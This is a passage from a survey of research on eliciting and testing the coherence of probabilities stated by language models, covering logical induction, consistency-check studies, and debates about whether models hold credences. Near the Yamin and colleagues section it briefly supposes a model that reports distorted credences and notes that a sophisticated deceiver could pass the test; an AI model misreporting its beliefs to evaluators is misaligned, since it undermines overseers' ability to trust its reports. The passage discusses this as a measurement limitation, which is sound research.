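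### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the Dutch book test instead of measuring how badly someone fails it. In their imagined market, each mathematical statement has a share that pays 1 if the statement is true, and the day's price is treated as the reasoner's credence. A slow deductive process outputs theorems over time. Traders try to profit from bad prices, but their computing time each day is bounded by a polynomial in the number of days so far, and their orders must vary continuously with the prices.

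A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, counting every truth assignment that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited amount until the theorem appears, and gains 0.50 a day from then on. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

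The paper gives an algorithm that produces one. It combines the traders into a single trader, adding more of them each day, and searches for prices at which this combined trader can make almost no profit. The continuity requirement ensures that such prices exist, even for a statement like "the price of this statement is below 0.50".

The prices of a logical inductor converge, and in the limit they are coherent and every theorem has a price of 1. They also improve long before proofs are found. If an efficient program can list a series of statements and their negations, the prices of a statement and its negation can't keep returning to 0.6 and 0.7, because a trader could sell a share of each and gain 0.30 every time. For digits of π so far out that nobody can predict them efficiently, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1 while the answer is still unknown.

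None of this constrains the prices on any particular day, since a trader can make only a finite profit from one day's mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable function gives, for every theorem, a day after which its price will stay above a threshold such as 0.99, because such a function would let us decide which statements are provable. They call the algorithm "ultimately impractical", and it doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about. It also can't become certain of every true universal claim as more of the claim's instances are confirmed, and neither can any other computable method whose credences are coherent in the limit.

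### What one can ask of a bounded reporter

An elicitor can reasonably demand coherence on a short list of questions. For ten basic propositions, the linear program has 1,024 unknowns, and a computer can solve it almost instantly to find how far the answers are from coherence and which bets would exploit them. The elicitor has to check all the answers together, because credences of 0.5 in "A and B", 0.5 in "A but not B" and 0.8 in A are incoherent even though any two of them are coherent. Passing the test doesn't show that the reporter's other credences are coherent. It also doesn't show that the reporter started with the credences it gave, since a reporter with credences of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.7 in its negation could pass by dividing both by 1.3.

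For mathematical questions, the elicitor can ask that a reporter's incoherence shrink as it computes more. The reporter might at first assign probability 0.1 to each possible value of the 87,653rd digit, but once it has had time to compute the digit, it should assign nearly 1 to the correct value. No general deadline is possible, but the elicitor can set one for a particular question if they know how long the computation takes.

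The questions should also be varied. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a billion statements whose truth depends on whether one distant digit of π is even. A reporter that can't compute the digit should give each statement a credence of 0.5, but the statements will turn out to be all true or all false, so the reporter will look badly calibrated.

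## How coherent are the probabilities that language models state?

An elicitor can test whether a language model's probabilities are coherent without knowing the outcomes. Researchers usually ask each question in a separate conversation, so that the model can't adjust one answer to suit another. This exposes any conflict between the answers, as it did for the forecaster who took one question at a time. The tests cover only the probabilities a model states, which may not agree with its choices.

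### Four tests and a worked violation

Most studies use one or more of these rules:

- **Complements.** The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.
- **Conjunctions.** "A and B" is no likelier than A. More generally, a claim is no likelier than anything it implies.
- **Total probability.** The probability of X equals P(Z)·P(X given Z) + P(not Z)·P(X given not Z).
- **Bayes' theorem.** When evidence arrives, the odds between two hypotheses change by a factor equal to the probability of the evidence under the first, divided by its probability under the second.

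Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave models sixty days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return, measured in standard deviations. In one case a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities sum to only 0.7833. A gambler who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one gains about 0.011 whatever the stock does.

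They measure incoherence as the largest profit of this kind for a total stake of 1, one of the rates from the previous section. A model that gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.7 to its negation scores 0.2. They tested 15 models on 14 events for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, and collected 365,100 answers, including those from their further experiments. Average incoherence varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216.

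### From GPT-3.5 to the first reasoning models

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, including 175 pairs of a question and its negation. Both models broke even the complement rule, which requires the two probabilities in each pair to sum to 1.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that would equal zero if the answers were coherent. The sums were furthest from zero when they added more terms than they subtracted, as also happens with people's answers.

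A systematic bias toward one half would explain why a model can pass one coherence test and fail another. Suppose each answer is 0.1 plus 0.8 times some coherent probability. The answers for an event and its negation still add up to 1, so the model passes the complement test. But its answers for "A" and "B but not A" add up to 0.1 more than its answer for "A or B", because the sum includes the added 0.1 twice and the single answer includes it only once.

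*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) introduces a set of 517 uncertain claims, each with its negation, a more specific version and a more general one. Freedman and Toni tested six models on 400 of the claims and GPT-4o on 100, and averaged five answers to each question. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 1, but GPT-4o's sum was off by more than 0.1 in 59% of cases. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the figure was 94%.

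GPT-4o gave the more specific claim a lower probability than the original in only 66% of pairs, and gave the more general claim a higher probability in 74%. These figures overstate the incoherence, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures. The probability axioms allow ties, and a model that rounds its answers will produce them, though Freedman and Toni argue that their paired claims always differ in probability.

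Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran the largest set of checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They applied ten rules to questions from prediction websites and news articles, with 500 sets of related questions for each rule. They counted a violation only if it was at least as bad as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. On the website questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, violated the complement rule in 58% of cases. In 27%, it violated the rule that a claim can't be more probable than something it implies.

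But o1-mini also gave clearly different answers to two paraphrases of the same question in 56% of cases. A negated question differs from the original in both wording and meaning, so we can't conclude from the 58% figure that negation itself caused the inconsistency.

### Noise, wording and stable incoherence

A model can fail a coherence test for at least three reasons. Its answers may vary at random when it gets the same question twice, they may depend on irrelevant features of the wording, or they may conflict every time, however the elicitor words the questions.

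Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much its answers vary at random. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times and got the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Averaging the five answers therefore reduced the model's incoherence only modestly.

Repeating a question word for word can't detect sensitivity to wording. When Andrews and Sarkar added an irrelevant remark to the questions, incoherence usually rose, in some cases about tenfold. Even a note that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning raised it. One of the two largest increases came from a remark that the person asking knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. If this remark pulled every answer toward 0.7, the answers for an event and its complement would add up to more than 1.

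Incoherence rose when the questions told the model to count how many past returns fell in each range and start from those proportions, even though this is a useful instruction. Incoherence fell when the questions included the counts instead.

Asking about all 14 events in one message almost eliminated the incoherence, so the model can evidently give coherent answers when it sees all the questions together. But those answers don't show what it would have said if asked each question alone.

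### The law of total probability in seven frontier models

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) tests whether a model's stated probabilities follow the law of total probability when the model has to infer a hidden fact from records. It uses several wordings to separate stable incoherence from other incoherence. In one item, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each source has been right before. The hidden fact is whether one source, a newspaper, is careful or careless.

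An exact calculation gives a probability of 0.258 that the newspaper is careful and 0.742 that it is careless. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these five probabilities in a separate conversation and compared its direct answer about the plant with the figure implied by its other four answers.

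The study measures the gap between a model's direct answer and the probability implied by its other answers in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For example, if the direct answer is 0.35 and the other answers imply 0.307, the gap is about 0.2. All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Some items gave every probability as a number, and others used only words such as "usually".

For a subset of items, Potash asked every question in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". Gaps of 0.3, 0 and −0.3 average to zero and look like noise, whereas three gaps of 0.3 indicate a stable conflict. Noisy gaps rarely cancel exactly even for a coherent model, so Potash subtracts the amount that noise should leave in the average.

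| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Variation across wordings | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

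The average gap varies about 4.5-fold between the most and least coherent models. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, it amounts to less than two percentage points. (The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it gives extra weight to large conflicts. DeepSeek V4-Pro is almost exact on most items and far off on a few.)

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average gap, but GLM's mostly scatters around zero as the wording changes. Averaging over wordings would therefore reduce GLM's gap but leave much of Gemini's. These estimates are rough because they come from only 57 items, and the data are compatible with no persistent gap for Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GLM 5.3.

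The persistent conflicts are mostly specific to particular items. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers were too high on average compared with its other answers, and Gemini's were too low, but these average differences explain little of the incoherence. Shifting every direct answer by a fixed amount would therefore not repair it.

All seven models were nearly coherent on the simulated items that stated every number. They also passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of all the possible hidden facts add up to 1, with a median error of at most 0.02. The gaps were largest when the evidence was described in words and the claim was true only if several linked claims were all true. On these items, the average gap was 0.80 for Haiku, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

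Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least. Because models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model, and the wording that drew more reasoning gave neither larger nor smaller gaps. This comparison uses only the natural variation in length, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model could not reason at all. However, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that asking an older and smaller model, Llama-3-8B, to think step by step reduced its average error on conjunctions from 0.244 to 0.144.

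Every item in Potash's study has a correct answer, so the gaps can be compared with actual errors. Within each model, direct answers tended to be less accurate when the gap was larger, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the average error was two to five times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1. Part of this connection is automatic, since two different answers to the same question can't both be right.

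An elicitor could therefore use large gaps to flag unreliable answers, but couldn't tell from the gap which answer to trust. When a model's two figures conflicted badly, the one calculated from its other answers was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

Potash gave the model each wording only once, so the variation across wordings also includes random variation. Separating all three causes would require several wordings and several repetitions of each. The three wordings were also very similar, and every conditional question used the same phrasing, so some of the persistent gap could still depend on how Potash asked.

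### A model trained to give calibrated probabilities

One might expect training for calibration to remove such conflicts. TypeSafe's Jev answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text, and TypeSafe describes it as trained for calibrated decisions. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev in September 2026 on 160 items, each with exactly three possible labels. For example, one sentence might entail another, contradict it or do neither.

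The test used 480 pairs of questions, each asking about a label and its negation. The two probabilities in a pair should sum to 1, and Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, was off by 0.122 on average when asked to write down a probability, and by 0.293 when the probability it assigned to "yes" as the next word was used instead.

The two methods also erred in opposite directions. Qwen's written probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to slightly more than 1 on average, while its next-word probabilities added up to about 0.74. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the next-word probabilities favored "no" for both the statement and its negation. At least some of the incoherence therefore comes from the elicitation method.

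Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Since exactly one label applies to each item, the average probability of a label should be 1/3, but Jev's average was 0.38. This is a calibration error as well as an incoherence, and Li and colleagues could detect it without knowing which label was correct.

Jev also gave statements of the form "the label is either X or Y" an average probability of about 0.62, when it should have been 2/3. A mild pull toward one half would produce both errors, as in Zhu and Griffiths's account of older models. But Jev's average for "the label is not X" was almost exactly 2/3, which shows no such pull.

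Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice and calculated that random variation alone would produce an average miss of about 0.013. The actual average miss was five times as large, so random variation doesn't fully explain Jev's incoherence. However, they didn't paraphrase the basic question, so they can't rule out an effect of wording. When there are three labels, "not X" and "either Y or Z" mean the same thing, but Jev's answers to them differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as the miss on negations.

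### Updating on evidence

The tests so far compare answers given on the same evidence or on a supposition. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond when evidence is added to the text. It covers models from five families, with up to about 14 billion parameters, that had not been trained to follow instructions.

These models don't state probabilities, so the researchers used the probabilities the models assign to words. In one example, the text to complete is "My favourite author is", and the two hypotheses are Shakespeare and Jane Austen. The evidence is a sentence in which the speaker says they prefer reading social observers. If a model assigns that sentence four times the probability after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's, then putting the sentence before "My favourite author is" should multiply the odds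 of Austen over Shakespeare by four.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the change in a model's log-odds that Bayes' theorem requires and the change that occurs. Over 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and context, it was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model about a hundred times as large. Across all the models, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of model size.

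A model can have a high coefficient and still update by the wrong amount. If it always moved half as far as it should, in log-odds, its coefficient would be a perfect 1. In fact, every model moved too little. For the smallest and largest models in each family, a line through the data had a slope between 0.30 and 0.48, where Bayes' theorem requires 1. At a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by four only about doubles them.

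Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although GPT-4 did better on their other tests. Imran and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two studies' results may come from the measure, because Fluri and colleagues measured the size of the error, which can penalize models for more confident answers. Neither study establishes how well current frontier models update. It is also unclear whether the probability a model assigns to the next words in a sentence about a favorite author is a credence.

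### Do more capable models contradict themselves less?

Larger models usually state more coherent probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths found smaller errors in the larger GPT and LLaMA models, and Freedman and Toni found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did better on complements than most smaller models. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities satisfied the complement rule almost perfectly. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models and found a correlation of 0.91 between their rankings by coherence and by Brier score.

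But the most coherent of those 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025. It did better than three more capable models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning settings and haven't shown that the ranking would be the same with other prompts or subjects.

Matta and colleagues compared nine models and found that model size did not track most of their measures of coherence. Their results on paraphrases are hard to interpret because they report that smaller models are more sensitive to rewording, but also that sensitivity increases with size within the LLaMA-3 family.

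Their main experiment shows how a model can pass a coherence test for a bad reason. They sampled 16 answers to each factual question from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, then asked it how likely each answer was to be correct. The model nearly always gave a probability close to 1. Its probabilities for different answers to the same question added up to about 6 on average, though they should add up to at most 1.

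The same model's probabilities for two-step questions were mostly coherent with its probabilities for the second steps alone. Answering the whole question correctly requires getting the second step right, so the whole can't be more probable than the second step. The stated probabilities broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, because nearly all the probabilities were close to 1.

When Matta and colleagues instead measured confidence by the share of the 16 samples that agreed, the rate of violations rose to 31%. Some of these violations may be noise, since a share estimated from 16 samples can easily be off by a tenth. They argue against this by showing that sensitivity to paraphrase didn't fall as they drew more samples, but sensitivity to paraphrase is a different measure from the rate of violations. Measuring confidence this way also assumes that the share of samples reflects how confident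 the model is.

The link between coherence and accuracy also depends on the rule. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, those that followed the rule for conditional probabilities more closely tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the complement rule, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

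They also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by removing its contradictions. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions, replaced its answers with a coherent set, and reported the new answer to the original question. This made the forecaster more coherent on the rules the program enforced, but did not reliably help with other rules or improve its accuracy.

This result is consistent with the theorem that some coherent set of forecasts always beats an incoherent one, because the theorem concerns the total score. When the forecaster with credences of 0.6 and 0.7 switches to 0.45 and 0.55, her penalty on the first question alone rises from 0.16 to about 0.30 if the bill passes.

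## Does a language model have a degree of belief to elicit?

A language model can write that an event has a probability of 0.7 without having a credence of 0.7, or any credence at all. Scoring rules are designed to give a forecaster a reason to report a credence she already has, and a language model may not have one. Philosophers disagree about what would settle whether models have credences. In 2026, several research groups compared the probabilities that models state with the models' choices and internal computations.

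### What would count as a credence

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if and only if attributing them explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that such a system needs no consciousness, sentience or intelligence, and that very simple creatures can qualify. In Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

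On this view, a model's credence is the number that, together with its preferences, best predicts its answers and choices as a whole. A report made under a scoring rule is only one of those answers, and explaining it requires a guess about the model's preferences as well as its credence. A report of 0.7 under the Brier score fits a model that has a credence of 0.7 and prefers the lowest penalty, but also one that has a credence of 0.6 and some preference for reporting high numbers, like the forecaster who collected a bonus of 0.2 times her report. We can distinguish these explanations only by observing more of the model's choices.

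Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the network instead. They point out that a model can't receive a payment based on its Brier score, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can read and alter every number the network computes, which nobody can do with a human forecaster. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a pattern in those numbers that marks a sentence as true or false, or as true with some level of confidence.

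"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four requirements for calling a pattern in a model's internal activations a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The pattern should be accurate on questions the model is in a position to answer. It should be coherent, which includes giving the same verdict on two sentences that mean the same thing. It should be uniform, so that one method of decoding works for statements about cities as well as arithmetic. The model should also use the pattern to work out what to write.

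If Herrmann and Levinstein are right, the quantity to elicit is the value that the pattern encodes, and a stated probability is evidence of that value only if the value helps to produce the statement. They use the scoring rule to measure how accurate the decoded credences are, rather than to give the model an incentive. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) look for both internal representations and dispositions to act.

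Skeptics deny that there is anything to decode. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who argues that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which. He says it may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda would be a figure of speech. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, a model that writes "0.7" has not stated a probability.

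Someone who doubts that a language model has degrees of belief can still score the probabilities it reports. An almanac that prints a chance of rain for every day of the year also has a Brier score, and a good score makes it useful. But an almanac can't form an expectation about its penalty, so whether the scoring rule is proper has no effect on what it prints. The score measures how well the printed probabilities predict the weather, without eliciting a degree of belief.

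Levinstein and Herrmann reply that Shanahan's argument confuses what training selects for with how the trained system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they came to track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. A system trained to predict text may likewise predict better if it tracks the truth. This reply leaves open whether any model has beliefs, but it makes that an empirical question.

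### Could the choices come from the stated probability?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ask a model for a probability in one conversation and for a decision in another. They then test whether a near-rational agent who held the stated probabilities could have made those decisions. Such an agent prefers actions with higher expected value, but may choose with some randomness or lean toward a default policy. Their only assumption about the agent's values is that the value of an action depends solely on the action and the true state of the world. Without that restriction, one could explain any choice by supposing that the agent liked making it in that case.

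Two conditions follow. The first is that the stated probability must reflect everything the agent knows about the outcome and uses in its choice. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.3 that each of 100 patients has a disease, and 30 of them have it. In separate decisions, the model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, of whom 18 have it, and not in the other 60, of whom 12 have it. The disease is more common among the patients it diagnosed, although it stated the same probability for everyone. A near-rational agent who held a credence of 0.3 in every case couldn't do this.

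The other condition is that as the stated probability of illness rises, the agent must shift toward actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill. An agent that reports random numbers and chooses at random fails this condition, though it would pass the first, which requires the stated probability to contain everything the agent knows. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, some near-rational agent with the stated credences would behave exactly as the model does.

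One study tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning on four medical tasks, such as judging whether a patient had structural heart disease. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities left out, though mostly in modest amounts. Using the decision along with the stated probability, rather than the probability alone, reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5 or 6% for the others, with wide margins of error.

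The models did better on the other condition. Their choices moved clearly in the right direction in nine combinations, and in six more the data were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed the same but never moved the wrong way. Only Llama, on a task about feverish children, clearly violated the condition. The models that did well on these tests did not necessarily follow the law of total probability, which coherence requires.

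The researchers also told the models that their probabilities would be graded by squared error, which is the Brier score. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, this changed the answers about as much as asking again did. These models may already have been giving their best estimates, or the announcement may have given them no incentive, as Herrmann and Levinstein would expect. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Llama's answers changed much more, although a strictly proper rule gives an honest forecaster no reason to change her report.

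Passing both conditions would not show that the stated number is the model's credence. Suppose a model acts on its credence p but always reports p², stating 0.64 when its credence is 0.8. The report still contains all the information in p, and the model's choices still move in the right direction as the report rises. The test does not specify the agent's values, so some set of values would make the distorted numbers fit its choices. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as a failure to falsify the report and note that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

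### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, specify the payoffs in many of their questions, so they can test the size of the number as well as its direction. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, the cases come from transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one. In the third, the cases describe survey experiments in social science, and the unknown is whether the average response was higher in one condition than in the other.

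For each case, the researchers collected 16 outputs. In three, the model gave the probability as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 were answers to four problems, each posed in three ways. For example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another stated that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. A third offered a bet that would gain 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. In all three, a model that maximizes its expected result should act if its credence is above 20%. The thresholds for the other three problems were 5%, 10% and one third.

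Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 outputs with one latent belief per case, a single unobserved number from 0 to 1. They assumed that the stated probability varies randomly around this number, that the model becomes more likely to act as the number rises, and that only this number connects the outputs to one another. Each kind of decision has its own threshold, at which the model acts half the time, and its own slope, which determines how sharply it switches. If the threshold is 0.2 and the latent belief is 0.3, the model acts 63% of the time with a slope of 1 and 90% of the time with a slope of 4.

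They estimated the thresholds and slopes from one set of cases and tested them on new ones. In each new case, they inferred the latent belief from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or inferred it from the decisions and predicted the answers. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order (0.5 for guessing).

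For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained about 60 to 90% of the variation in the outputs. Less capable models scored much lower, and scores broadly tracked a general capability index. In the weaker models, the chance of acting rose only slowly and noisily with the latent belief, while the stronger models came closer to switching at a definite threshold.

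A single number can fit almost any behavior if the curves that connect it to the outputs are flexible enough. Smolin and Wilder guard against this by requiring every curve to have a simple shape and rise with the latent belief. They also tried more flexible curves and two latent numbers per case, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions for any of the nine models in any domain.

They also tested whether the predictions transfer to unfamiliar questions. They fitted the curves on two ways of posing the decision, such as thresholds and costs, and predicted choices in a third, such as bets. They also fitted the curves on two domains and predicted choices in a third, then predicted choices where both the framing and the domain were new. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked the choices almost perfectly and explained about 60 to 80% of the variation. For weaker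 models, the predictions were much less accurate than on familiar questions. The transfer is stronger evidence than the original fit, because a purely statistical summary of past answers about thresholds gives no reason to expect a particular answer to a bet.

An elicitor can mostly learn a capable model's latent belief by asking for it. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, the single stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive success they got by using all the other outputs. The stated probability was much less informative for weak models.

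Comparing the fitted thresholds with the instructed ones shows whether the number also works as a probability. Smolin and Wilder tie the scale of the latent belief to the stated probabilities, so if a model acted on a credence of 0.1 but stated 0.2, its latent belief would be estimated as 0.2. Its fitted threshold would then be 0.2 when the instructed threshold was 0.1. A similar mismatch would reveal the model that reports p². For GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plot, the fitted thresholds were close to the instructed ones. This leaves little room for a systematic distortion in its stated probabilities, unless it also distorts its choices to match.

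In the weaker models, the thresholds depended on how the question framed the decision. These models often needed a higher latent belief to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action described in terms of costs. A risk-averse person might do the same, and Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether it is irrational. They conclude that even these models have something like degrees of belief, but may not hold them as probabilities.

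The method tests one proposition at a time, so it can't detect conflicts between propositions. One of the Werewolf games starts with eight players, two of them werewolves. The werewolves have eliminated one innocent player, and the model sees the game from the viewpoint of another innocent player. Both werewolves must therefore be among the other six, so the probabilities for those six should add up to 2. Suppose a model has a latent belief of 0.6 about each of them, for a total of 3.6. If its bets, votes and reports are all consistent with 0.6 whichever player the question names, it could still pass the test perfectly. The experiment tests whether a model has a degree of belief about each question, but not whether those degrees of belief are coherent.

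The results also apply only to single decisions about yes-or-no questions and to cases in which all 16 answers were readable. The readability requirement excluded few cases for most models but 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

An interpretationist now has good evidence that capable models have credences in these domains. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could grant every result and still refuse to call the latent number a belief. But it has become harder to compare these models to an encyclopedia, which can contain the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda but doesn't accept a bet on it at one price and refuse it at another.

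### Stated probabilities and stated reasons

A model may be able to state its probability without being able to explain its choice. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested four models, each with and without extended reasoning, on pairs of options. The model had to choose one option in each pair and name the attribute that mattered most. For example, two drugs might be rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them, with neither drug better on everything.

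Freedman and Toni fitted a simple weighted sum of the attributes to each model's choices. These sums predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems, but the attribute a model named was the most influential one in its sum only 61% of the time. Mismatches were more common when the two most influential attributes were close in influence. The mismatch rate was 42% in the quarter of cases where they were closest and 11% where they were furthest apart.

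To find out which account was more accurate, the researchers took 314 cases in which the two disagreed and removed one attribute from the description. Removing the attribute that the weighted sum identified changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute that the model had named. But the models were not naming attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, the models named symmetry as decisive in about 0.3% of cases.

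They call the result "superficial belief", after the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that belief consists of stable patterns in what a system says and does. They measured something closer to a preference than to a credence, because the weights describe how much each attribute matters, not how likely anything is. The experiment suggests that an elicitor should not rely on a model's explanation of a probability to find out what the probability is based on, though it doesn't undermine the finding that capable models state their probabilities well.

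### The model, the conversation or the persona

One set of trained weights can run in thousands of conversations at once. The belief might belong to the weights, to an instance (the weights together with the text of one conversation), or to a persona (a character that the model adopts in some conversations).

In a comment on the Substack blog pauldfr, Goldstein argues that each conversation with a model is its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a single set of beliefs for the model as a whole, and he attributes the same view to Lederman and the philosopher David Chalmers.

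Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's belief belongs entirely to its weights. They asked a model to reason in words about a case, such as how likely a player was to be a werewolf, without asking for a number. They did this five times per case, producing five different lines of reasoning. They then made five copies of each conversation and asked every copy for a probability. If the belief belonged entirely to the weights, a copy's answer wouldn't depend on which line of reasoning it started from.

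For Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, the line of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the probabilities each model gave for the same case. The rest was variation between copies that shared the same reasoning.

In a larger version, Smolin and Wilder collected all 16 outputs from copies of each conversation. They then predicted some of these outputs from others, using either copies that shared the same reasoning or copies with different reasoning about the same case. Predictions across different reasoning were usually well above chance, so conversations with the same weights tend to have similar beliefs. Predictions within the same reasoning were generally better, sometimes much better, so the conversation has a belief that the weights only partly determine. The experiment didn't vary the persona, so it doesn't show how much the persona matters.

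Herrmann and Levinstein had left open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time. A belief should change when a conversation supplies new evidence. In the branching experiment, however, all the conversations about a case started with the same evidence, and they diverged because the model generates its reasoning partly at random.

This may explain part of what Yamin and colleagues found, since they asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. If the model reached a different credence in each, the decision would contain information that the stated probability lacked, even if the model answered honestly both times. The failure would then show a disagreement between two agents, one per conversation, rather than a single agent knowing more than it said.

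Tests of coherence that use separate conversations raise the same problem. Suppose a model assigns a bill a 0.6 probability of passing in one conversation and a 0.7 probability of failing in another. If each conversation is its own agent, both agents could be coherent, with credences of 0.6 and 0.3 that the bill will pass. But random differences between conversations can't explain conflicts that persist however often the elicitor asks.

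Branching a conversation can test a single line of reasoning for coherence. The elicitor could let the model reason about the bill, copy the conversation, and ask one copy for the probability that the bill passes and the other for the probability that it fails. The copies would share the reasoning, but neither could see the other's answer.

One might also treat the weights as a committee, with each conversation as a member, and use the range of their answers as a credal set. The forecaster's range for the urn was 0.3 to 1 because her evidence was consistent with every value in it. But the range across conversations depends partly on how much randomness the user allows when the model generates text, a setting unrelated to the evidence about kidney disease or werewolves.

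### Reading beliefs from the network

Behavioral tests infer a model's belief from what it writes. Researchers also try to read the belief from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. They use a probe, a small separate program that takes only these activations as input and outputs a number they hope to interpret as the model's credence.

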